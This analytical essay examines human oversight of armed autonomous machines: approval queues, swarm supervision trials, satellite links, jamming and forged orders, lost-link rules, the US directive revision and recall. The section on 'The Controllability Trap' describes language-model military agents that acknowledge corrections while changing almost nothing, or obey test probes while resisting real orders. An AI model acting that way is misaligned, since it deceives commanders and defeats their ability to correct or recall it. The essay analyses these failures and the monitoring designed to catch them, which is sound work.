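If two-thirds of the requests are for launchers in open ground, more than a kilometre from any building, the commander could approve all such attacks in advance. Only one request a minute would then reach the reviewer. At 30 seconds per request, the reviewer would be busy half the time and would answer within a minute on average. By approving a policy for these attacks instead of each target, the commander would give the reviewer time for the difficult cases.

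If the force approves launchers in open ground as targets in advance, nobody will check the tractor there that the classifier mistakes for one. If the force later doubles its machines, the queue for human approval will grow again, and the obvious remedy will be to approve another class of target in advance. An armed force that keeps shortening the queue this way could remove human review from most of its attacks without ever deciding to.

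### One commander and a hundred robots

The most detailed field evidence comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme in which DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran six exercises in mock towns at US military training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied two commanders during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

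The commander wore a virtual-reality headset in a concrete building with no view of the robots. These were small drones and ground vehicles that cost roughly $750 to $3,900 each. Commanders rarely steered the robots; they launched phases of a plan the team had written beforehand, or chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and let the software pick the robots. In an Oregon State University account, Adams compared this to a quarterback choosing a play.

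Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. A model used these to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale of 0 to 100, and the researchers counted 60 or more as overload. They measured 12 shifts. Because of rain, four of these took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated robots. About 3 percent of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) were in the overload range. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions.

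The work was often hard for reasons other than the number of robots. The longest overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, while a commander was trying to get simulated vehicles to respond during a day of network failures. Another time, the robots' position reports arrived at least half a minute late, but the commander kept assigning tasks. "We were flying blind," the commander said afterwards. Both commanders disliked choosing individual robots, which one called tedious and error-prone. Running a prepared plan took little effort, but one commander found it nerve-racking because "a single signal misstep can have very negative consequences", which is also true of command by policy in general.

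Ordinary soldiers might do worse than the headline result, because both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for three to eight hours a week. The researchers also could not fit an eye tracker into the headset, so they never measured visual workload, which one commander considered the largest part of the job. They instead used an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft, and an average could hide moments when the commander had too much to look at.

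In the measured shifts, a lone commander passed 100 vehicles only if simulated ones are counted. On the day important visitors came to watch, one commander sent out 74 real robots in the first 35 minutes and reached 103 vehicles after the team added 30 simulated ones. The shift with 140 real robots had two commanders. Many other people were involved, including those who changed batteries and watched for accidents. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team with five kinds of job, in which the swarm commander did not operate the swarm directly.

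The trial's biggest limitation as evidence about armed machines is that nobody made a lethal decision. Printed tags represented enemy fighters, civilians and bombs. The robots' cameras could read the tags easily, and software looked up what each one meant. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that uncertain identifications might increase the commander's workload. In earlier exercises the team had found live video of little use outdoors, because the images were poor, bandwidth was short and robots were often out of contact. A commander who had to see every target before approving an attack would often have had no usable image. So the trial is good evidence that one trained person can direct roughly a hundred robots by plan, but hardly any evidence that this person could also judge their targets.

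Newer research hasn't filled that gap. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Viewers were less accurate when a clip had at least eight more drones than the one before. When the number fell slightly, accuracy barely changed. Some viewers felt relieved by the drop, but viewers generally rated the smaller clip at least as demanding as a clip of the same size that followed one with the same number of drones. The task was much simpler than commanding a swarm, but the results suggest that a supervisor who suddenly takes over a colleague's machines is more likely to miss something. Grosvenor and colleagues keep a human with override authority over their simulated teams of 200 aircraft,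 but 200 is how many aircraft the software can coordinate, which may be far more than the human can follow.

### Telling a clever move from a fault

Supervision becomes harder when machines can find their own solutions. If an ordinary autopilot does something unexpected, the pilot can assume that it has gone wrong. Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate one of the service's new autonomous combat aircraft, argues that this assumption no longer holds for these aircraft. If one corner of a patrol area closes, a human pilot would make a small change to the route, but the software might cut across the area to cover more ground. That could be an improvement or a mistake, and a supervisor on the ground may not be able to tell which.

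In its first live flight on one of these aircraft, the control software only had to hold height and speed and stay inside an area on a map. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search took over and put the aircraft on a planned heading. An expert was on call throughout the test. Someone supervising thirty aircraft in combat would have much less help, and would have to keep track of the other twenty-nine while investigating one. If it takes two minutes to work out whether a machine with a neglect time of two minutes is broken, the fan-out falls to 2.

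Search recommends that the Air Force write a manual that rates how hard each task is for the software. The ratings would use error rates measured in simulators and account for how much attention the supervisor can spare. A pilot chasing an enemy fighter, for instance, might be able to send an instruction only once every five minutes. Such ratings seem better than intuition, though Search notes that the error rates will be misleading if the sensors perform worse in combat than in the simulator.

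Stepping in at once can also make matters worse. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* describes swarms that are heading to one goal when a person gives them another, and that sometimes reach the new goal sooner if the person waits before giving the order. But waiting is only safe if the machine can't do serious harm in the meantime. A supervisor can usually watch a strange flight path for a minute, but may have no time to respond to a strange choice of target. It therefore makes sense to give machines more freedom in how they move than in what they attack. Search expects software on the Air Force's aircraft to eventually handle everything from engine start to landing except choosing targets and using weapons.

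### Approving without checking

A person with enough time to review a target may still not review it properly. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer despite evidence against it. Patriot crews in 2003 had learned to trust their system in this way. Another is loss of vigilance during long quiet spells, which Hawley warned the Army about. Cummings and Mitchell note that supervisors can lose track of the situation when they are overloaded or bored. A reviewer may be too rushed to check requests that arrive three times a minute, and may stop expecting mistakes if only three arrive a day and all of them are correct.

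*Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, asks when human validation of targets in Ukraine becomes rubber-stamping. The country's Avengers software can pick out up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera footage, and people then validate the targets. The weekly total alone doesn't show whether they are rubber-stamping. Spending thirty seconds on each of 12,000 items would take 100 hours a week, which three people could do, while five minutes on each would take 1,000 hours, or 25 people working full time.

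The Cipher Brief suggests limiting how many priority alerts one person receives, and treating approval rates near 100 percent under heavy load as a warning. Suppose 5 percent of proposed targets are wrong and a reviewer rejects 1 percent of all proposals. Even if every rejection is correct, the reviewer catches only one wrong target in five. But if only 1 percent of the targets are wrong, a reviewer with the same 99 percent approval rate could have made no mistakes, and commanders usually won't know how many targets are wrong. A better test is to add known false targets to the queue and count how many the reviewer rejects, as airports do with baggage screeners. The software would have to ensure that approving a false target never triggered a real attack.

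The screen's design also affects how well a person can supervise. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report mainly about disaster response, Longo (2026) warns that operators can keep formal responsibility while losing any practical chance to interrupt or disagree. An operator with 12 seconds, one picture and two buttons is in roughly that position. A third button, "I can't tell", would help, provided the engagement policy treated it as a refusal.

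### The strikes on Iran

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, people approved strikes at high volume. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven supports the people who plan strikes and is not itself an autonomous weapon, but these planners face the same problem as the reviewer with sixty machines.

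A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each approval could have taken much longer. If twenty people were on duty around the clock, each could have spent almost half an hour per target, and planners may have checked many of the targets long before the war. To judge the quality of the approvals, one would need to know how many people reviewed the targets, how long they took and how many they rejected.

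One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and the cause is disputed. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Claude, a model made by Anthropic. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know whether Claude had played any part in that strike.

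The reported explanations call for different remedies, and a human could have made the final decision under any of them. If the intelligence was out of date, a reviewer could have studied it for half an hour and still approved the strike, so an expiry date on the information would have been more useful than extra time. If reviewers trusted the software too much, more time might have helped, but only if they also had independent evidence to check its output against. If someone had already given a warning, the process lacked a rule that halts a strike until somebody answers the warning.

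## Satellite links, lost contact and recall

A person's approval or veto counts only if it reaches the machine in time. Beyond a few tens of kilometres, the message often has to go by satellite, because hills and the curve of the Earth block direct radio. How good the link must be depends on what the person is using it for.

### What piloting and policy need from a link

A geostationary satellite stays over one point on the equator, at a height of about 35,800 kilometres. A signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to go up to it and back down. The pilot sees the drone's video at least that late, and the pilot's command takes at least another 0.24 seconds to reach the drone. In the combined 0.48 seconds, a car at 60 km/h moves 8 metres, not counting the pilot's reaction time. For years the US Air Force flew its Reaper drones through such satellites but kept a second crew near the runway to handle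 take-off and landing over direct radio.

A satellite at 550 kilometres, roughly the height of many of SpaceX's Starlink satellites, cuts the signal's trip to about 4 milliseconds. Processing and the ground network usually bring the total to a few tens of milliseconds, which is short enough for a remote pilot.

Someone commanding by policy would hardly notice a quarter-second delay, because an order such as "stay away from this road until noon" is just as useful when it arrives that much later.

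The two kinds of command differ even more in how much data they need. Fifty pilots who each need video at 3 megabits per second need 150 megabits per second in total for as long as they fly. An update to an engagement policy takes a few kilobytes. Sending 4 kilobytes to each of fifty machines takes 1.6 megabits, which the link for one video feed could carry in about half a second.

Approvals need an intermediate amount of bandwidth, because the reviewer needs something to look at. If sixty machines together send three requests a minute, as in the queuing example, and each request includes a 200-kilobyte photograph, the traffic averages 80 kilobits a second, less than 3 percent of what one video feed uses.

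| Level of involvement | What the link must carry | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Continuous video and commands, with little delay | The machine has no pilot |
| Approving each target | A picture and an answer | The machine can't start new attacks |
| Supervising with a veto | Regular reports, and a stop order at any moment | Attacks continue and nobody can stop them |
| Setting conditions in advance | Any changes to the order after launch | Attacks continue under the last order received |

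An outage affects the operator's veto most. If operators can reach an operator-supervised weapon only by radio and the radio fails, the weapon operates as an unsupervised autonomous weapon until the link returns.

Command by policy tolerates delay well but outages badly. In a 30-minute outage, a vehicle moving at 60 km/h can travel 30 kilometres under an unchanged order. A civilian car at the same speed can cover 10 kilometres in ten minutes, so a commander who knows that the roads within 10 kilometres of the target are empty can rely on that for only ten minutes.

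The commander may also be slow to notice the outage. A remote pilot sees the video freeze, but machines working under a policy may have nothing to report for long periods. Unless they check in regularly, their silence could mean that they are working normally, jammed or destroyed.

### When a private company runs the link

Ukraine's armed forces rely heavily on Starlink, and they have lost the service for several different reasons. On 24 July 2025 it failed worldwide for about two and a half hours, and SpaceX blamed its internal software. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, reported that Starlink was down along the whole front and that crews flew combat missions without video. CNN reported that about 1,300 Ukrainian military terminals went offline in October 2022 because of a funding problem.

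SpaceX has also deliberately withheld coverage. In September 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk, who runs the company, to enable Starlink near Crimea so that explosive sea drones could attack the Russian fleet, and he refused. Walter Isaacson's biography originally said that Musk had switched the service off, but Isaacson later corrected the account because coverage there had not been on. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling drones.

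Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in late September 2022, and that at least a hundred terminals lost their connection. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Even if that report is wrong, an armed force can lose contact with its machines through a software fault, an unpaid bill or the decision of a company's owner. These episodes don't show how often such losses happen, since the public hears mainly about large failures.

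Command by policy could make a force less dependent on any one company, because a policy of a few kilobytes can go through an older geostationary satellite or a slow long-range radio, neither of which could carry fifty video feeds. Even the approvals in the example, at 80 kilobits a second, might fit through a modest backup link. But a force that has lost its link at a bad moment may instead stop requiring approvals, which would be cheaper than buying a backup.

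### Jamming, forged orders and captured machines

An enemy can also attack the link. Jamming drowns out a signal with noise. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver treats as real. Spoofing satellite navigation is more dangerous than jamming it, because the estimated position can be kilometres off and still look precise. The machine may then calculate that it is inside its permitted area and far from any hospital when neither is true.

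Forged orders are easier to stop. There are three standard defences, and each one closes a gap that the others leave:

- Authentication. The commander's system attaches a code to each order that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the machine checks the code. An enemy can't write a new order, but can record a real "weapons free" order at 06:00 and send it again at 09:00, after the commander has changed the status to tight.
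- Sequence numbers. Each order has a higher number than the one before, and the machine ignores any order whose number isn't higher than the last it accepted. The 06:00 order therefore fails at 09:00 if the machine received the later one. But an enemy could stop order 8 from arriving, keep a copy and deliver it three hours later to a machine that has only reached order 7.
- Expiry. Order 8 carries an end time, so the machine rejects the late copy. This needs a reliable clock, and machines that take the time from satellite navigation may lose that too when an enemy spoofs it.

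None of these defences helps if the enemy jams the order to change from weapons free to weapons tight. The commander can guard against this by making the weapons-free permission expire unless headquarters renews it, say every 15 minutes. Machines cut off by jamming then revert to weapons tight when the permission runs out.

The drawback is that an enemy with a jammer can keep every unit from attacking while the jamming lasts. Better cryptography can't remove this tradeoff. When a machine receives no signal, its policy must either permit force or forbid it, and the commander must decide which mistake would be worse. In a valley with a main road, attacking refugees because a stop order didn't arrive seems much worse than letting a launcher escape.

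Captured machines create another problem because they contain keys, software and the engagement policy. If all thirty machines share one secret key, an enemy who extracts it from one of them could forge orders to the other twenty-nine. Digital signatures avoid this because the commander signs orders with a private key that stays at headquarters, and the machines carry only a public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. The enemy might still use the captured machine to send false reports under its name. The policy is also hard to hide from someone who has the machine, and an enemy who knows what the machines won't attack can exploit that.

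The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires protection against tampering and cyberattack, and AI that can withstand spoofing. It leaves the choice of methods to other standards and to the people who build the weapons.

### What a machine does when it loses contact

Lost-link behaviour is what a machine is set to do when it can no longer receive signals from its commander. The designers must first decide how much silence counts as losing contact. Suppose headquarters sends a short signal every 10 seconds and one in twenty goes missing at random. If a single missing signal counts, each machine will raise a false alarm about every three minutes. If three in a row must go missing, each machine will raise one about once a day, so a group of thirty will raise one about every 47 minutes. Under this rule, the machines will also take about half a minute to detect a real outage.

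A machine that has lost contact has four basic options.

It can return to base. This preserves the machine and ends the danger to civilians, but an enemy could then clear the valley of all thirty machines with one jammer, and perhaps follow them to their launch site. If the enemy is also jamming satellite navigation, some may not find their way back.

A unit that loses contact can wait by circling or stopping where it is. That makes sense for an outage of a minute or two, but half an hour of circling would use a quarter of a two-hour flight, in a place where the enemy already has a jammer and may have guns.

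A machine that loses its link can continue as ordered, so the enemy gains much less from jamming. But nobody can correct a mistake in its order, or update the order for anything that has changed since the link failed.

The machine can also keep searching without using force, record what it finds and report when contact returns. But a launcher may fire in the meantime, or the enemy may shoot the machine down before it can report.

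For the search in the valley, continuing without force seems the best default, since the usual harm is a delay and some lost targets. The same default would be a poor choice for a weapon defending a ship against incoming missiles. A policy can also combine the options. For example, a machine could wait for two minutes, search without force for the next twenty and then go home.

The hardest case is a machine that loses contact while attacking a target a person has already chosen. If it always broke off, a jammer beside the target would be enough to protect it. Just Security reports that early versions of the American Switchblade 600 drone could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, and that operators gave up control only for the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators chose the final targets on their screens, and the drones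 could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal.

The case for continuing is much weaker when a machine chooses a new target after losing contact. The Russian V2U can reportedly do this where radio control doesn't work. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, but its manufacturer, STM, disputes this. The two kinds of attack may look the same from the ground, so an investigator would need the machine's records to find out when the link failed and whether anyone had already selected the target.

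### The clause that disappeared from the US directive

The 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting and engaging their own targets after "degraded or lost communications". They could still attack an individual target or specific target group that an authorised operator had already selected. The rule would have allowed a drone to finish its dive at a chosen tank, but not to look for another if the first escaped.

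The 2023 text doesn't contain this clause. The corresponding paragraph now exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no mode intended for use as autonomous weapons. The directive mentions lost or degraded communications only in its glossary, which lists "communications degradation" with jamming, spoofing and decoys as possible causes of failure.

This matters less than it may seem for a drone deliberately built to hunt on its own once its link fails, because it would normally need senior approval under both versions. Under the 2012 version it would have failed the condition for skipping the review, and under the 2023 version it would count as having an autonomous mode.

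The change from the 2012 clause to the 2023 directive matters more for a drone that isn't supposed to seek out targets on its own but might do so because of a fault or a careless setting. Under the 2012 clause, designers had to prevent this specific behaviour, and a tester could check this by cutting the link. The 2023 directive has a more general duty to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. A sensible tester would still cut the link, but the directive no longer specifies how the drone must then behave.

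A weapon that can't keep to its intended limits must break off or get operator input, and this rule partly covers lost contact. With the link down, such a weapon can't get input, so it has to break off. But a weapon can lose contact while it is still well inside its area and time window, and then the rule may not apply. To cover that case, the commander would have to make a working link one of the limits.

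Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, reviewed the new text for a Washington think tank in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. The changes he considered most significant don't include the missing clause, but he does point out a related change to the exemption from senior review for supervised defensive weapons. The old exemption applied only where people were present, so that someone could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The new one also covers networked weapons with nobody beside them, and supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. By Scharre's reading, the Pentagon could now put a system like Aegis on an uncrewed ship without special approval. Nobody would be aboard to turn a key and stop the missiles, so a stop order would have to come over the link.

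Some of the other changes are stricter. The 2012 version required limits only on time, and the 2023 version also requires limits on area. Scharre takes this to mean that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons without both. But testing and training now only have to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will behave as intended, where they once had to "ensure" it.

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate, agreed that it did not radically change the 2012 policy. That is a fair description of the document as a whole, but on lost contact the revision dropped a specific safeguard while exempting more weapons that depend on a link for supervision.

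The update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 could restore the clause. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a hasty revision, and asked how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. The old wording would not be enough for command by policy, because it covered only semi-autonomous weapons. A better clause would also require every order to an autonomous weapon to state what the weapon does without a link and how long it may keep using force.

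### What a recall needs

A recall is an order for machines to stop attacking and either return or stand down. It works only if the machines receive and obey it before they release their weapons. The commander also needs confirmation that the machines have stopped, because other decisions may depend on it.

Delivery is harder with many machines than with one. Suppose a recall has a 95 percent chance of reaching each machine, independently of the others. The chance that it reaches all thirty is:

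**0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21, or about 21 percent**

If a recall order has a 95 percent chance of reaching each of thirty machines, it misses 1.5 of them on average. If headquarters sends the order twice and the attempts are independent, the chance of reaching all thirty rises to 93 percent. With three attempts it is over 99 percent. But if one machine is behind a hill, the hill may block all three attempts. Repeating the order therefore works well against random noise but poorly against terrain or jamming, where a second route, such as a relay through another machine, would help more.

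A machine that receives a recall must also give it priority over everything else. This is fairly simple to arrange when conventional software controls the weapon, because designers can have a separate component block firing when a recall arrives. If a planning program weighs the recall against its other goals, designers can't be as sure that the recall will take effect.

If a machine doesn't reply to a recall order, the commander can't tell whether the order or the reply was lost. Confirming the reply doesn't remove the doubt, because that confirmation can also be lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, and they have proved that two parties can't become certain of a joint plan by exchanging messages over a link that may lose any of them.

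An expiry time gives the commander a fallback when machines don't confirm a recall. Suppose ambulances need to enter the valley at 07:30 and two of the thirty machines haven't confirmed. If permission to attack lapses at 07:45 unless headquarters renews it, the commander can let it lapse and hold the ambulances for 15 minutes. The delay is still a drawback, and the method depends on the machines' clocks and software working. Without an expiry time, the commander might have to wait until the machines' batteries were certain to have run out.

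Finally, the recall must arrive in time. A drone that attacks by flying into its target will take 36 seconds to arrive if it begins its run from one kilometre away at 100 km/h. If the operator takes 10 seconds to notice a mistake and 10 to decide on a recall, about 16 seconds remain. A geostationary satellite link adds only a quarter of a second of delay, so a faster link would hardly help, but a 20-second outage would make the recall too late.

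Weapons also differ in how late they can be stopped. The drone might be able to turn away in its last few seconds, and the Aegis crew in the simulator destroyed their own missile in flight, but many missiles and all ordinary bombs cannot be recalled once released. Recall therefore works best on machines that are still searching and is least reliable on those already attacking, which are usually the ones the commander most wants to stop.

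### The Controllability Trap

The most detailed recent proposal for keeping control of such machines is *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), which deals with military agents built on language models. Unlike simpler machines, these agents could acknowledge a correction and then make a new plan that leaves their behaviour almost unchanged, which Sahoo calls "correction absorption". A commander who asked only for an acknowledgement would believe the order had worked.

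Sahoo proposes testing obedience during the mission with small, harmless commands, such as turning a secondary sensor slightly. The agent must not be able to tell these probes from ordinary orders, or it could comply with the probes and resist the orders that matter. The probes would also be useful for simpler machines, because they test the link and the response to commands before anyone needs a recall.

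Another measure is a cumulative limit on irreversible acts. Each act gets a score from 0, for something that the agent can fully undo, to 1, for something permanent, such as passing on an authorisation to release a weapon. The machine keeps a running total:

**Budget used = sum of the scores of all acts so far**

When the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the machine must pause and ask a person for new authority. A second limit applies to the group's combined total. The purpose is to catch a series of small steps that each look acceptable but together commit the force to something serious.

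The group can exceed its shared limit when contact fails, because no machine can then track how much the others have used. In Sahoo's example, eight drones have a limit of 5 each and a group limit of 25. If jamming separated them, they could use a total of 40 without any drone exceeding its own limit. To guarantee the group limit, the commander would have to lower each drone's limit to 3.125 or less.

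Regular check-ins reduce this problem. In the example, each drone must send a summary of its state every 15 minutes, and the operator must confirm it. A drone that misses a check-in may perform only reversible acts until contact returns, so it continues without force. However, this restriction can start up to 15 minutes after the link fails. If the link fails just after a check-in, a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h could cover 15 kilometres before it lost permission to attack.

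The framework combines six measurements into a Control Quality Score between 0 and 1:

- how well the machine interprets orders
- how much it changes its behaviour when corrected
- how closely its beliefs match the operator's
- how much of its budget is left
- how recently it checked in
- what share of the group responds correctly and is acting consistently with its orders

The overall score is the lowest of the six, so a good result on one can't offset a bad result on another. Below 0.6, machines may perform only reversible acts. Below 0.4, they need explicit approval for anything except holding position and protecting themselves. Below 0.2, they enter a preset safe state, such as returning to base, holding position or powering down. A separate layer enforces these restrictions, so the agent can't bypass them through its own reasoning. To work during an outage, at least part of that layer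 would have to be on the machine.

If several machines stop responding, the framework prescribes four steps:

1. Send probes to find out which machines still respond correctly.
2. Isolate the others, by excluding them from the group's communications or confining them to an area.
3. Reorganise the responsive machines into a smaller group.
4. Try to recover the isolated machines, starting with the most dangerous, by contacting them directly, retrieving them or deactivating them.

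The second step protects the group from false information, but the isolated machine could still harm people. A machine that ignores commands will also ignore a new boundary sent by radio, so the boundary has to be stored before launch in a component that the faulty software can't override. The first step also can't distinguish a machine that is ignoring commands from one that is jammed or destroyed. If isolation began at the framework's alert level of 0.7, nine of thirty armed machines could stop responding before it started. One unresponsive armed machine should probably be enough to trigger isolation.

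The only evidence for all this is a worked example on paper. Eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing, and after 23 minutes an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target, which three of them accept. When the commander tells those three to disregard the target, two comply, but the third moves only 40 percent of its sensor time elsewhere. The score falls from 0.92 to 0.58, and all eight drones lose permission for irreversible acts. The commander then resets the third drone's beliefs about the target, and the group is back to normal 22 minutes after the false data arrived.

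Sahoo chose these numbers, so the example shows how the parts are meant to fit together but doesn't test whether they would work. He acknowledges that the measurements still need calibration and that the extra monitoring could overload operators. The drones in the example are also unarmed.

Some of the settings already conflict. Suppose an armed machine has a budget of 5 and each attack costs 1. After two attacks, 60 percent of the budget is left, and after three, 40 percent. Because the lowest measurement sets the overall score, the third attack brings the score down to 0.4 and the machine loses permission to attack. It cannot use its last two attacks unless the commander steps in. This mistake is on the safe side, but a commander who had counted on five attacks would be surprised when the machine stopped after three.

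Sahoo also recognises that an enemy could exploit the safeguards by using false data or jamming to lower the score until the machines stopped attacking, which he calls "denial-of-governance". He suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random within approved ranges. That would make the machines harder for an enemy to manipulate, but also less predictable to their own commander, who needs to know how they will behave when setting conditions in advance.

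Much of this could be tested without weapons. A force could fly thirty unarmed drones under a realistic policy, jam some of them without warning and order a recall. It could then record how many stopped, how long each took and how many simulated attacks they made before stopping.

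## What armed forces delegate today

Armed forces already let many drones fly themselves and let some look for targets. Far fewer drones attack targets that no person has approved, and those cases are much harder to confirm. News reports often call a drone "autonomous" if it does any of these things. To judge a particular case, readers need to know what a person specified, what the machine decided, how many machines took part, and whether the evidence comes from combat, a trial or an announcement.

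The word "swarm" is used just as loosely. *Drone Swarms* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, reserves it for drones that exchange information, reassign targets after losses and change their behaviour as a group. By that definition, a hundred drones launched together on pre-programmed routes are only a large salvo. In August 2026, Militarnyi judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used real swarms at scale.

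The number of drones in a demonstration is also weak evidence of which decisions the operator hands over, which is what matters for command by policy. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, notes that researchers had already controlled 50 drones from one ground station in 2015, and that a US fighter jet released about 100 small drones in a 2016 demonstration.

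### Piloted strikes and the Delta system

In an ordinary Ukrainian or Russian drone strike, people still make nearly every decision. CSIS counts a crew of three to six: a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. Software often helps recognise targets and navigate, but according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Ukrainian systems typically don't carry out the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking a target by themselves. There is more combat evidence for this way of fighting than for any other in this field.

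Ukraine fields around 400 types of drones, and a battlefield management system called Delta connects them. Volunteers started it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. It has since gained tools that keep drones out of each other's way, distinguish friendly forces from enemy ones, analyse live video and carry secure messages. Its data come from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians, who report sightings through a chatbot.

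Delta is orchestration software at an early stage. It tracks whose drone is where, which any program needs to know before it can divide an order among them. CSIS expects such software to select targets and weapons eventually, but for now people choose them using what Delta shows. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod, and Russian drone units already use Glaz/Groza, a set of tools that civilians developed.

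### Swarmer's groups of three

The Ukrainian startup Swarmer goes further with software that lets several drones divide an attack among themselves, and Ukrainian units have used it in combat. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the operator and the drones split the work. The operator sets a zone to search. A reconnaissance drone looks for enemy positions and marks them in its video, and the operator then orders a strike and can abort it. The drones decide when each bomber attacks, based on distance, battery power and remaining munitions, and they keep attacking until they detect that the target has been destroyed.

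Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes a night operation in which three drones "independently decided when to strike". It also reports the founder, Serhii Kupriienko, as saying that the operator designates a search area and commands the drones to attack once the target is located. This could mean that the operator sees the target and then gives the order, or that the operator gives the order beforehand and it takes effect when the drones find something, which would be a very different kind of weapon.

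The first reading is probably right. *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes the operator ordering strikes on targets marked in the video. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision on whether to engage. They develop such systems and want NATO to adopt them, so they have a reason to stress human control. But a Ukrainian officer whose unit uses the software gave a similar account: "You set the target and they do the rest."

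Each of the two bombers in a typical group can carry as many as 25 small bombs, so one order may release 50 of them along a trench, and the drones determine when to stop. The operator can limit transmissions to the group to one a minute to make jamming harder. An abort order may then have to wait almost a minute, even if a soldier in the trench is trying to surrender.

The company's advertised numbers are far above what units use:

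| Drones in one group | Status |
|---|---|
| 3 | Usual in combat |
| Up to 8 | Used by some units |
| 25 | Tested |
| 100 or more | Test planned in 2025 |
| 690 | Advertised maximum |

The number eight comes from the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor. A year later, Militarnyi still cited three, eight and twenty-five as the relevant scale, so there is little public sign that combat groups have grown.

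Kupriienko told Defense One (*This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming*, 2025) that Swarmer's software cuts a crew from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and a drone operator. That is a large reduction, but three people for three drones is still one person per drone. The reduction would be much greater if the same three people could run 25 drones. RUSI adds that counts of drone operators leave out the drivers, engineers and bomb assemblers who support them, and the software doesn't replace those people.

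Fink and Westlake put the total at more than 100,000 combat missions using Swarmer's software since April 2024, or a little over 3,000 a month. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, so even at three drones per mission, the software would be running on about 5 percent of them at most. Many of the missions probably weren't swarm attacks. In September 2025, when Kupriienko counted 70,000 operations, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine just changed warfare forever with AI-guided attack drone swarms* put the number of swarm operations at just over a hundred. *Drone Swarms Go to War* attributes that figure to a single unit, so the total may have been higher, but it would have to be hundreds of times higher to account for most of the 70,000.

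### Operation Spiderweb

In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine used 117 small drones hidden deep inside Russia to attack bombers at air bases thousands of kilometres from the front. Each drone reportedly had its own pilot. RUSI calls the drones "partially autonomous" because autopilot software and machine vision helped to fly them. Militarnyi notes that they did not work as a collective, although people often cite the operation as a swarm attack. Most of the ingenuity was in the planning, which took eighteen months.

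The targets were strategic bombers, which suit command by policy about as well as any target can because they are large, distinctive and parked in known places with few civilians nearby. Ukraine still seems to have wanted a person to choose each one.

### Russia's long-range salvos and the V2U

In its largest drone attacks, Russia delegates only movement to the drones. CSIS counts about 5,300 Shahed-type drones launched at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, compared with 222 missiles. People choose the targets and routes before launch, and the drones generally fly those routes. Militarnyi finds no public evidence that hundreds of Shaheds divide targets among themselves or reorganise an attack in flight.

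The V2U, a small attack drone, is the most important Russian case because it may choose its own targets. Ukrainian military intelligence examined recovered drones and concluded that the V2U can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025). Russia has reportedly used it in groups of two to about six. The Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov has described strikes that suggest some cooperation between the drones, though the intelligence agency did not address cooperation.

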